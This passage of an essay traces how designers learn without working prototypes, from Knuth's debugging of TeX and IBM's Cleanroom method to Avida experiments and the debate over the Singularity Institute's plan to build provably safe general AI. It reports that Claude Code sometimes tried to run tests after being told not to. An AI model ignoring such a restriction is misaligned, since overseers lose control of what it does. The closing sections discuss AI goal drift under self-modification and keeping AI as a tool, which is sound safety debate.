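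Programmers had known for decades that waiting like this was risky. The builders of EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, had assumed that writing a program was a matter of thinking hard. *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008) recounts that the second program they ran, in May 1949, was supposed to print a table of prime numbers but printed an incorrect one. Although they understood prime numbers, they needed two more days to get a correct version running.

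### What Knuth had before the first run

Knuth had seen a small version of TeX working before he began writing his own. In the summer of 1977 he left a specification of the language with two graduate students, Frank Liang and Michael Plass, and went to China. In mid-September they handed him a page that their program had typeset. The program covered only about 15 per cent of the language, and its data structures would not have supported the rest, so Knuth started again. But the students had chosen their 15 per cent so that a short text could go through from start to finish, which made the program a working intermediate system, though a very weak one. Knuth said that this made it easy to imagine a complete system. He also wrote and debugged the hyphenation routine separately, over three days in October, since it hardly depended on the rest.

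Knuth had thought his specification for TeX was quite complete, but while turning it into code he found a question it hadn't settled about every 15 minutes, and had to decide on the spot what TeX should do. He estimated that if he had left the job to his students, they would have needed hundreds of meetings with him. He concluded that the designer of a new kind of system must take a full part in programming it. He learned all this without running anything, so a programmer can evidently find many gaps in a plan just by having to write it out exactly.

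By 9 February 1978 the program was complete, and the compiler found no errors of syntax in it. Knuth then spent another month drawing fonts, which his test pages needed. (In a 2006 interview, Web of Stories' *Working on TeX*, he remembered entering nothing into the computer until March, but his diary from 1978 is the better source.)

Structured programming made Knuth confident enough in his code to leave it untested while it existed only on paper. In this style, a programmer builds everything from a few simple patterns, such as loops and choices, so that he can reason about each piece separately. Knuth also wanted to save work. To test half a program, a programmer has to write dummy versions of the missing half and later throw them away. By waiting, Knuth could test every part with the rest of the real program in place. He admitted that in January he had a few qualms about the code he had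 written in September.

### 237 errors in 18 days

The program had about 4,600 statements. Knuth used a debugger to execute them one at a time, and he ran at full speed only through parts he had already seen working. TeX passed its first test after 132 hours of debugging over 18 days, by which time the log had 237 entries, about one for every 19 statements. Writing the program had taken him 41 days. Debugging took about 30 per cent of the time he spent on the program, compared with about 70 per cent under his older habits.

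Most of the early entries in Knuth's log are slips. For example, he had typed a minus where his draft had a plus, and he had swapped "before" and "after", so that TeX started hyphenating words just before a formula and stopped just after it. The program produced its first page on the fifth day, and after a week the log had 101 entries, all of which Knuth considered minor.

On the ninth day Knuth reached the code for tables and found that his algorithms were quite wrong. To line up the columns, TeX has to recognise the marks that separate one entry from the next. Knuth had planned to handle these marks at a late stage of processing, along with ordinary commands. But an entry can itself contain a table with its own separators, so the program has to catch the marks while it is still reading the text. His first repair failed. He went to bed, woke up with a better idea, replaced it with another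 before he got to the computer, and then performed what he called "major surgery". The problem took two days to fix, and the fix introduced a new error in the routine that fetches the next piece of text. Knuth had stopped suspecting that routine because it had worked more than 100,000 times, and he found the error only by adding code that continually checked the program's data.

After Knuth's article appeared, Sharam Hekmatpour of Melbourne University attacked this way of working, which he called "Big Bang" testing, in an online discussion group for software engineers. His main complaint, quoted by Lutz (1989) in *Re: The Errors of TEX*, was that it leaves no time to reconsider the design. He said the errors appear all at once and depend on each other, so that "you don't know what's causing what". Hekmatpour had spent two years on a program of his own, including six months of testing, first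 testing most modules alone and then testing the modules as he joined them together. He guessed that Knuth's approach might have cut the six months to three, but doubted that the whole thing would have worked in the end (quoted in another reply, Greggo 1989).

Knuth's record counts against Hekmatpour's point about tangled errors. By stepping through the program in the order in which it ran, Knuth found most of his mistakes one at a time, and he logged one about every 33 minutes. But he had written all 4,600 statements himself within the past six months. A team whose members each know one part of a much larger program would find it harder to tell whose mistake they were looking at. Hekmatpour's point about the design is stronger. Greggo suggested that he himself had really been redesigning his program little by little as he tested, while Knuth designed everything, tested everything, and then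 redesigned everything, which fairly describes what Knuth went on to do.

### Changes that only use could suggest

Knuth sorted the errors in his log into fifteen kinds. Nine are bugs, which he had to correct. They range from typing mistakes to what he called surprises, where parts of the program affected each other in ways he had not foreseen. The other six are enhancements, which changed what TeX was supposed to do. Knuth counted these as errors too, reasoning that a program needs a new feature only if its design was deficient.

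Most of the early entries in Knuth's log are bugs, but the share of enhancements grew once he began using TeX. In May 1978 he started typesetting a 700-page volume of his own textbook. The first 250 pages or so led to 69 entries, of which 29 were bugs and 40 were enhancements, or about one new idea for every six pages. He had ideas at about the same rate while writing the user manual, because explaining TeX forced him to think about it as a whole. Other people started using it in August. They made mistakes he hadn't anticipated and wanted things he hadn't considered, and one by one he replaced choices fixed in the program, such as how much space to leave in certain places, with settings that users could change. He resisted one visitor's suggestion that users be able to do calculations within TeX, but later made this a basic part of the language.

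When Knuth started writing TeX, he called it the final version. In August 1979, with 420 entries in the log, he thought it was essentially complete, but by the following year he had decided to scrap it and write a new version, TeX82. He wrote that the original had served its purpose, which was to accumulate enough experience to show what such a language ought to be. It had turned out to be the kind of first version that Fred Brooks said programmers should plan to throw away.

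Knuth again wrote the whole of TeX82 before running any of it. He had tested the first TeX on sample pages from his textbook, because he couldn't say what the program should do until he had seen how its pages looked. By 1982 his experience with that program had given him a specification for the new one, so he could write a test full of constructions that no sensible user would try and work out the correct output by hand. He didn't record how many errors he found while getting TeX82 to pass this test, a count that would have shown how much the specification helped. Of the 330 changes he logged between then and May 1987, the vast majority were enhancements.

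The log had 865 entries by September 1988. A later edition, also called *The Errors of TEX*, ends with number 957 in January 2021. Some of the late entries are plain bugs. In November 1987 Knuth replaced a routine for multiplying negative fractions that could give −304 instead of −64. The rules of multiplication specify the right answer exactly, and the complete program had been in print as a book for more than a year. Wayne Sullivan was the first of its readers and many users to notice the error.

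### Cleanroom: programmers who may not run their code

Lutz pointed out in his reply that IBM had turned something like Knuth's practice into an official method. Harlan Mills and his colleagues developed it around 1980 and called it Cleanroom, after the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make computer chips. Chip makers keep dust out because they can't remove it afterwards, and Mills wanted programmers to likewise keep errors out. Programmers using the method are not allowed to run their code or, in the strict version, even to compile it.

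Cleanroom development starts with a specification that says what each part of the program must do for every possible input. Linger, who worked on the method at IBM, describes it in terms of "box structures". For an email program, for example, the team first describes a black box, in which the response to a command such as "show the next message" depends only on the commands that came before. Then it replaces that history with stored data, here a list of messages, and checks that the responses stay the same. Finally it writes the procedure that reads and updates the list. The team can compare each more detailed description with the one before it.

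The programmers then have to convince each other that the code does what the specification requires. Suppose a loop subtracts *d* from *r* for as long as *r* is at least *d*, and its programmer claims that it leaves the remainder of *r* divided by *d*, where both are whole numbers, *d* is positive and *r* isn't negative. The loop must stop, because *r* gets smaller each time. If *r* is smaller than *d* to begin with, the loop does nothing, which is correct because *r* is its own remainder. Otherwise, subtracting *d* once doesn't change the remainder, so if the loop gives the right answer for the smaller number, it also gives the right answer for the larger one. This argument covers every *r* and *d*, whereas a test covers only one pair. One of the first errors in Knuth's log was a loop that never moved on to its next item and would have run forever. Checking whether the loop must stop would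 have caught it.

Such arguments are usually informal and can contain mistakes. (A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step, removes most of that risk but takes far more work.) A separate team therefore runs the program on randomly drawn inputs, with each kind of input as frequent as it would be in real use, and estimates how long the program will run between failures. These tests are meant to measure reliability, and the programmers are not supposed to rely on them to find bugs.

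Cleanroom projects do produce working intermediate systems. The programmers deliver their code in increments, each adding functions to the last, and the testers run each increment as it arrives. Individual programmers do not run their own code, but the project as a whole still gets execution feedback every few weeks.

Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, reported on three projects that worked this way: a 40,000-line IBM language product, a 35,000-line flight program for an Air Force helicopter, and a 45,000-line planning system for NASA. Typical increments had 5,000 lines or more. They concluded that human checking, even when informal, could replace debugging by the programmers. It is impressive that programs of this size were fit for testing without anyone having debugged them. But the people reporting the success had developed the method, and no other team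 wrote the same programs in the usual way for comparison.

### Fifteen student teams

Selby, Basili and Baker made such a comparison in *Cleanroom Software Development* (1986). They gave 15 teams of three students at the University of Maryland six weeks to write the same electronic mail system. The students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982 and could check their syntax but not run their code. The other five took the course in 1983 and could run and debug their code as they liked. The finished programs were between 800 and 2,300 lines long.

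Six of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered at least 91 per cent of the required functions. As a group, the Cleanroom teams met the requirements more completely than the five other teams, and their programs passed a larger share of the final tests. All ten made every scheduled delivery, while only two of the other five did. The Cleanroom teams' code also had more comments and simpler branching. Of the Cleanroom students, 86 per cent at least somewhat missed the satisfaction of seeing their program run, but 81 per cent said they would use the method again.

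The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters didn't assign students to the methods at random. Everyone in a given year used the same method, so that the Cleanroom teams wouldn't try harder because they knew they were competing against an older one. The experimenters argued that any difference between the years favoured the 1983 group, which learned about modular design earlier in the course. The control group was also small, with only five teams. For the question of design leaps, the most important limitation is that both groups had a tester. Selby ran every team's program at milestones one or two weeks apart and told the team which cases had worked. The Cleanroom students therefore waited only a week or two between test results, whereas Knuth went six months without running his code. The experiment suggests that students who can run their programs whenever they like may do so as a substitute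 for thinking, but it doesn't suggest that a project can do without running anything.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also tried Cleanroom on production software. Baker and Michael Dyer of IBM advised the project, according to the acknowledgements in NASA's case study. Baker had taught the Maryland course and was an author of the experiment, and Dyer was an author of the 1987 report. So a small group of people produced or advised on most of this early evidence. That is normal for a new method, but it calls for some caution about how well Cleanroom works for teams without such help.

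### Prototyping against specifying

The Maryland students received a document describing what to build, and the testers could ask eleven experienced users of an existing mail system how often they used each function. The students therefore had a clear goal. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, studied how a team should decide what to build. Seven teams wrote versions of the same small program, each 2,000 to 4,000 instructions long. Four began by writing specifications, and three began by building a prototype and trying it out.

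The prototyping teams produced programs that performed about as well as those of the teams that wrote specifications, with about 40 per cent less code and 45 per cent less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but somewhat less robust, and they offered somewhat less functionality. The teams that wrote specifications had more coherent designs, whose parts were easier to fit together. This is about what one would expect from Knuth's log. A specification helps programmers make the parts agree with each other, and a running program gives them a better idea of what users will find convenient or superfluous. Seven teams are too few to establish the percentages precisely, but the pattern is plausible.

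Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) wrote a decade later that most authors agreed that projects need both, in proportions that depend on the situation, though few said how to combine them. Selby and colleagues suggested that a team could build a prototype to find out what its users need, write that down, throw the prototype away, and then use Cleanroom for the real program. Knuth had by then done roughly this with his two versions of TeX, though he hadn't planned to.

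### AI agents that may not run code

AI coding agents make it possible to repeat such comparisons on a larger scale, because an experimenter can give the same agent the same task with and without permission to run anything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Run or Not to Run* with three agents and 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in well-known open-source programs such as the web framework Django. An agent gets the program and a description of the bug, and must change the code to pass tests that the agent hasn't seen. Half the tasks came from a selection called Lite and half from one called Verified. The table gives the percentage of bugs each agent repaired.

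| Agent and model | Tasks | Told not to run code | Free to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents together made 274 successful repairs in 400 attempts without running code, and 279 when they could run it. The difference could easily be chance, but it could also be real. With 100 tasks in each row, the experimenters could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in only one of the six rows. The savings from not running code were much clearer, with Claude Code using less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and about half the time.

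Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite being told not to. Most of the programs the tests needed were missing, so these attempts produced a usable result only about once every three tasks. As a further check, Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright for the Verified tasks. The agent then repaired 63 of the 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it had no restrictions.

The models may have seen the repairs during training, and two checks by Lin and colleagues do little to rule this out. They compared the changes an agent made with and without running code, and found them identical in 24 per cent of cases for Claude Code and 1 per cent for Codex. They take this as evidence that the agents weren't reciting from memory, but a model that remembers roughly how Django's developers fixed a bug can write the same fix differently. They also point out that Qwen's training ended before the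 Verified selection came out, but the fixes had been public for years before anyone selected them for a benchmark.

Their explanation of the result is more convincing. The commercial agents found the right file more than 95 per cent of the time without running anything, and in over half of the cases they made a single edit and never revised it. When agents that were free to run code still failed, their repairs had passed the tests they chose to run in 81 to 100 per cent of the failures. An agent that has misunderstood the bug tends to test for the wrong behaviour, and the test then confirms the misunderstanding. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a test based on a wrong idea of what the program should do can lead the agent to a wrong repair. Knuth had a similar problem with TeX. He had to check the output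 of his own torture test by eye, and twice discovered that part of it had been wrong all along.

So these agents could repair familiar programs about as well by reading them as by running them, though most programmers would probably have expected a larger gap. But as with the port of Bun, each agent started from a program that people had been running for years. It also had a report from somebody who had seen that program fail, so the task already included feedback from execution. The experiment doesn't cover writing Django from nothing, which would be much closer to Knuth's situation in 1977.

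### What a correct specification can replace

Cleanroom's industrial projects and the Maryland students' work are evidence that programmers who have an exact specification can replace much of the running with reading and argument. Even Knuth might have avoided his trouble with tables by thinking more on paper. He seems to have wanted tables inside tables from the beginning, so if he had tried to prove that his algorithm could handle them, the proof should have failed and shown him why.

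Trying to prove TeX correct could not have led Knuth to the 40 enhancements he made while typesetting his first 250 pages. A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, and by then TeX largely did. Knuth had no written account of what makes a page look good or a command easy to remember. He found out by typing commands and by looking at pages, which he could at least compare with centuries of well-printed books.

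The designers of a general AI could write exact specifications for some of its parts, such as the software that stores its data or divides calculations among chips, and those parts might well work the first time anyone ran them together. No one has yet written an exact specification for general intelligence, and even a perfect one wouldn't tell the designers how to train a system to meet it. They would usually have to find that out by experiment.

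## Avida: digital organisms with and without rewarded intermediate steps

When designers have to learn by experiment, a lot depends on whether they can save the part of an attempt that went well. Herbert Simon, an early researcher in both organisations and AI, calculated how much this can matter. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Tempus adds one part at a time, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora joins ten parts into a piece that holds together, then ten of those pieces into a larger one, then ten of the larger ones into a watch.

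Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora finishes a ten-part piece with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. He has to complete 111 such pieces for each watch, but he loses only a few parts when interrupted. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon's shortcut counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, but most attempts run to ten.

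Hora's advantage shrinks quickly as interruptions become rarer. If the chance of an interruption were one in 1,000 at each part, Tempus would need only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If the phone never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, since he has 1,000 pieces to put in place and Hora has 1,110.

The story also assumes that an unfinished watch falls apart, but unfinished designs usually don't. The code Knuth wrote in September 1977 was still on paper in January, and when he found a mistake he could correct it and keep the rest.

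Simon's second example is closer to a designer's situation. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to need fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. Nothing falls apart here, but without the clicks the burglar learns nothing from a wrong combination, even if nine of the ten dials are right. A click doesn't partly open the safe, though, so the example supports testing components at least as much as running complete but weaker systems.

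### Programs that copy themselves

Simon chose the conditions of both examples himself. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tried a less artificial test with Avida, a system in which short computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves with occasional errors that produce new variants. Each run began with 3,600 identical copies of a program with 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Whenever a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into a different one, and sometimes the program omitted an instruction or added an extra one. Each new copy replaced an existing program, so the fastest copiers gradually took over.

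A program could read strings of 32 binary digits, and Avida executed its instructions faster if the program output the correct result of any of nine logic functions on those strings. The table lists the functions and the factor by which each one increased a program's speed.

| Function | Output is 1 where | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input digit is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | the two digits are not both 1 | 2 |
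| AND | both digits are 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first digit is 1 or the second is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one digit is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first digit is 1 and the second is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | both digits are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | the digits differ | 16 |
| EQU | the digits are the same | 32 |

The factors multiply, so a program that performed both NAND and EQU ran 64 times as fast. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, so a program has to build every other function by combining nands with instructions that read, move and output data. EQU takes at least five nands, more than any other function in the table. No single copying error in the original program could produce even the simplest of the nine functions.

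EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where all nine functions earned a reward, and in none of the 50 where only EQU did. The second group produced more variants, about 21 million per population compared with 12 million, because its programs tended to stay shorter and reproduce faster. With no successes in 50 populations, the second group's true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, but that is far below the first group's 46 per cent.

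Lenski and colleagues also tried withholding the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, and at least once under every combination, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. They did not report trials with between three and seven rewards missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how wide a gap between rewarded steps evolution can cross, which is the kind of number Fox was asking for.

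The results agree with Gall's law, but they also depend on how the experimenters set the rewards. In their 2003 commentary *Evolution*, Barton and Zuidema of the University of Edinburgh pointed out that EQU evolved because the reward scheme allowed a series of beneficial steps leading up to it. Lenski and colleagues had expected the objection that they had rigged the experiment. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, so an experiment on evolution ought to include them. This is a good defence in biology, but engineers often have no such series to follow. The experimenters set each reward according to how many nands the function needs, which they could do only because they already knew how to build all nine functions.

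### Getting worse before getting better

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population from the original program to the first one that performed EQU. The line of descent had 111 steps, counting only the generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of these, 45 made the program fitter (quicker to reproduce), 48 made no difference, and 18 made it less fit. The most harmful was step 110, in which a changed instruction destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two copies of this version ever existed. The next step produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful change, the program could no longer perform EQU. They found the same pattern in two more of the 23 successful populations.

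The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and it could no longer perform EQU if the researchers disabled any one of 35 of them. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. Rewarding the simpler functions therefore preserved code that EQU would later use, which helps explain why the rewards mattered so much. But the program had lost NAND one step earlier, and the change that produced EQU also removed AND. Its descendants went through almost 200 more steps before they could perform all nine functions.

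Barton and Zuidema found the harmful steps less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did. If a change lowers fitness by a fraction *s*, programs with it last for about 1/*s* generations, and a second change has to rescue them within that time. If the second change has probability *μ* per generation, it arrives in time in roughly *μ*/*s* of cases. With a fitness loss of one half and an error rate of 0.0025, that is about one case in 200. This is common enough to matter in a population of thousands over thousands of generations, but Barton and Zuidema thought such a rescue would be unlikely in most real organisms, whose genes mutate far less often.

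Ten years later Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested the value of harmful steps by preventing them. In some Avida populations they replaced every harmful change with a neutral or beneficial one. These populations ended up less fit than the ones they left alone. Covert wrote in a blog post that harmful changes that later proved useful were very rare. The team found 36 of them in 50 populations that each ran for 45,000 generations, and only 11 of those were necessary for further progress. The benefit of allowing harmful changes shrank or vanished when the team made copying errors much more or much less frequent.

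A software team that rejected every change that made its program temporarily worse could get stuck in the same way. But programmers can take a working program apart because they already have some idea of how they will put it back together, so they don't have to rely on a second change arriving in time by chance.

### Building an adder from useful parts

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, ran a comparable experiment on electronic circuits. Their simulation began with a single NAND gate. At each step it wired together between two and twelve existing components at random and compared the result with a list of needs. If the new circuit met a need better or more efficiently than any earlier one, the simulation stored it as a component for later circuits.

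The hardest need was an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring would practically never produce the adder directly. With a short list of simpler needs leading up to it, the simulation found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When the list left out the full adder, which adds two digits plus a carry from the previous column, the simulation didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

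In Avida, by contrast, EQU could evolve without a reward for any particular simpler function, probably because many routes lead to EQU, while nearly every route to a long adder goes through something like a full adder. When Arthur and Polak replaced their intermediate needs with randomly chosen functions of the same size, the replacements didn't work as well. Evidently an intermediate circuit has to do something the final circuit can use, as well as being simpler and working. Arthur and Polak could choose such circuits because engineers had worked out how to build adders long before.

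### Searching without aiming at the goal

Someone who doesn't know the route needs another way to decide which partial results to keep. The obvious rule, keeping whatever comes closest to the goal, can fail. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots in a maze. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary program varied the networks and chose which ones to breed from. In one version, the program favoured robots that ended up near the goal. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot on the right path first had to pass through places that scored worse. The program tended to keep the robots in the dead ends and discard those on the right path.

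The other version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, ignored the goal except to check whether a robot had reached it. The program recorded where each robot stopped, measured the average distance from there to the nearest stopping points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones, and favoured the robots with the largest averages. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Favouring closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, and choosing robots at random in 4. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a later comparison of such methods, reports results from even harder mazes. In one of them, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and the goal-directed method in none. In the hardest, novelty search succeeded in 48.

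Keeping a variety of partial results, as novelty search does, helps only if enough of them are useful. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the maze's outer walls, which let robots wander into empty space where almost every stopping point was new and none was useful. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-directed method solved it in 2.

Novelty search tried about 35,000 robots on average before it solved the hard maze, so these results don't support design leaps. But they suggest that a project can depend on systems that look like poor attempts at its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of its earlier versions for this reason. A useful step may not even look like an attempt at the goal. Arthur and Polak give the example of the amplifier circuit, which engineers built in 1912 from the triode vacuum tube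 and other existing components. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and the two together led to radio transmitters and eventually to broadcasting. An amplifier can't broadcast by itself, so someone looking for weak early broadcasting stations would have overlooked it. Likewise, if a general AI appeared with no known weaker general AI before it, its builders might still have relied on many working systems of other kinds.

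### How far foresight reaches

Unlike evolution, human designers can plan ahead. Lenski's team wrote an EQU program by hand in only 19 instructions. It couldn't copy itself, but it performed the logic that none of the 50 populations had discovered in about 21 million tries each. People also design adders without wiring them at random. The failures of unrewarded evolution are therefore very weak evidence that human designers need a working system at each step.

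Anyone looking down on Lehman and Stanley's maze could also see the way out within seconds, but the maze is meant to represent problems where nobody can see the route to a solution in advance. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the typical predicament in most areas of interest.

Lenski's team could figure out how to compute EQU because they had an exact definition of the function and knew what each of Avida's 26 instructions did. They could work out on paper what a program would output and compare it with the definition. Babbage could do the same for his tables, but the designers of a general AI mostly couldn't.

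Simon thought that people solve problems by trial and error, guided by the results of earlier trials on the same problem and by experience with similar problems. Designers who skip the trials have to rely on that experience, which helps less as the new problem becomes less like the old ones. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the related argument that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a searcher learns from measuring how close each attempt comes to it. The evidence comes from small tasks of increasing difficulty, so extending the argument to general AI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

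Even without a theory, designers have big advantages over random copying errors. They can choose experiments that will be informative and work out why one failed. They can also borrow good parts from other people's designs, whereas Avida's programs in the 2003 experiment reproduced asexually and couldn't combine useful code from two lines of descent. People should therefore be able to cross much wider gaps than Avida's populations did, but none of these experiments measured how much wider. The hand-written EQU program is the only direct example of a person crossing such a gap in Avida, and it has to handle only four combinations of input digits.

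## The Singularity Institute's plan: theory before any running general AI

The Singularity Institute believed that the first run of a general AI might kill everyone. The designers discussed so far had risked little. When Babbage's engine jammed, the engineers freed it by hand, and when TeX failed, Knuth lost a few hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, held that an AI far more capable than people would reshape the world to suit its goals, that people couldn't stop it, and that even a small mistake in those goals would probably be fatal. He called an AI that acts for human benefit a Friendly AI. If he was right, a faulty prototype could do as much damage as a faulty final version, so it would be dangerous to follow Brooks's advice to build one version and throw it away.

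### The plan and Yudkowsky's objection to the description

According to Fox and Sotala, the institute planned to first develop a complete theory, including a formal account of what people value and of how an AI should make decisions. It would then implement the theory as a safe general AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky protested that this was a straw man and that he had never sought a perfect guarantee of safety.

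Another LessWrong commenter summed up the plan as finding a theory, designing an AI to match it and implementing the design. Yudkowsky replied that the institute had programmers too, and that they knew why one-pass waterfall projects fail. His rule was to work on the most promising problem at any given time and never to build anything they didn't yet know how to make safe. They would test an idea by building something if they could, unless they understood so little that the test itself might be catastrophic. He expected such cases to be rare. His example was the claim that a self-improving AI would keep improving beyond the human level, which nobody can test directly without creating the danger. He thought they could nearly always test narrower claims some other way.

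So the plan allowed working intermediate systems, but not the ones closest to the goal, from which researchers would also learn the most. In practice the institute was building almost nothing. Yudkowsky said that the most relevant problems at the time concerned idealised reasoners that have unlimited computing power and so cannot be run.

### A billion modifications

Yudkowsky's main argument against Fox and Sotala concerned AIs that rewrite their own programs, since any change might damage the AI's goals. If each change independently has probability *p* of doing so, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this probability for a billion changes.

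| Risk at each change | Chance that the goals survive a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | less than 10^−434 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.99 |

Most engineers would be delighted with a failure rate of one in a million, but here it makes disaster practically certain.

Testing can't establish rates as low as those in the bottom rows. If testers watch *N* changes and see no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 3/*N*. To show that it is below one in 100 billion, they would have to watch 300 billion changes and recognise every damaged goal. A proof can cover every case at once, as the Cleanroom programmers' argument about the remainder loop did. Yudkowsky therefore hoped for an AI that made only changes it could show to be harmless. He thought this might be feasible because a computer chip carries out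 instructions in an almost perfectly predictable way, although logic limits how far a program can prove that its own reasoning is sound.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that surviving earlier changes has no bearing on surviving later ones. Suppose one checking procedure approves every change. If the procedure is sound, no harmful change ever gets through, and if it has a flaw, one eventually will. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the AI's goals have at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving, whether it makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky would have agreed, since he wanted to replace a risk that recurs at every change with one that the designers face once. He was describing the kind of AI that nobody should build, not predicting that every self-improving AI must run independent risks.

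The risk might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If it is 1/4 at the first change, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance of surviving stays above one half however many changes follow. But if the risk is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* changes is 1/(*n* + 1), which is about one in a billion after a billion changes. Survival therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls, which nobody knows. The risk could even rise, if a more capable AI attempted more ambitious changes.

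The figure of a billion is also a guess. An AI that went through a hundred large redesigns, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging its goals, would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals intact. With only a hundred redesigns, people could inspect each one and undo the bad ones. The calculation is therefore a good argument against letting a program rewrite itself at great speed under a very reliable but imperfect checker. It is a much weaker argument against running a general AI that can't rewrite itself, or that does so only after people have checked the change.

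### Theory without feedback

Fox and Sotala thought that a team using rules of thumb and imperfect techniques would finish long before a team that waited for a theory. The world would then get an unsafe general AI anyway, so they wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. They also pointed out that a proof applies to a design, while the program that implements it will contain compromises and mistakes. Babbage's carry mechanism, for example, was sound in principle, but he drew the wheels turning the wrong way. Even a design with a proof would therefore need the same ordinary safeguards other teams needed.

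Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was harsher in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He reasoned that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and that this plan would stake everything on a complicated theory that no experiment had tested.

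To show how such a theory might fail, Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later discover an error in the proof or in the definition of security it used, even after decades of work on how to do such proofs. Karnofsky added that the theory's definition might express exactly the values the AI's programmers had in mind, and those values might still be catastrophic. Or the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had changed a good deal of the world. The comparison with cryptography is a good one, but cryptographers find many of their mistakes because other people attack the schemes and publish the results, and the institute would have lacked that check.

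Karnofsky wanted the feedback to come from what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent, in his terms, would work out the best action and carry it out. He thought a general AI could run as a tool, since nearly all software can, and that people could then use it to study safety and to try out a set of goals before giving them to an agent. Such a tool would be a very advanced working intermediate system. He granted that some programmers might build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals, but he expected people in that much of a hurry to ignore safety theory too. The coding agents that ported Bun were already agents in his sense, because they ran the commands they had chosen. A general AI may well be able to run as a tool, but builders who can sell an agent won't necessarily keep it a tool.

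Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that nobody would ever have a proof to rely on. A proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would require a formal definition of human benefit, and moral philosophers have long failed to formalise morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, whose laws physicists don't yet fully know. Goertzel and Pitt were themselves building an open-source general AI, OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute had helped to found.

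They proposed that AI systems and the theory of their ethics should advance together. At each stage of intelligence, researchers would gather data from the systems they had, revise the theory, and change the designs accordingly. This works only if the stages come slowly enough to leave time for revision. Goertzel and Pitt concluded, a little surprisingly, that people should start building in earnest as soon as possible. The same ideas would advance more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, so an early start would give theorists more time to keep up. (They noted the irony, and said that this was why they were working on OpenCog.)

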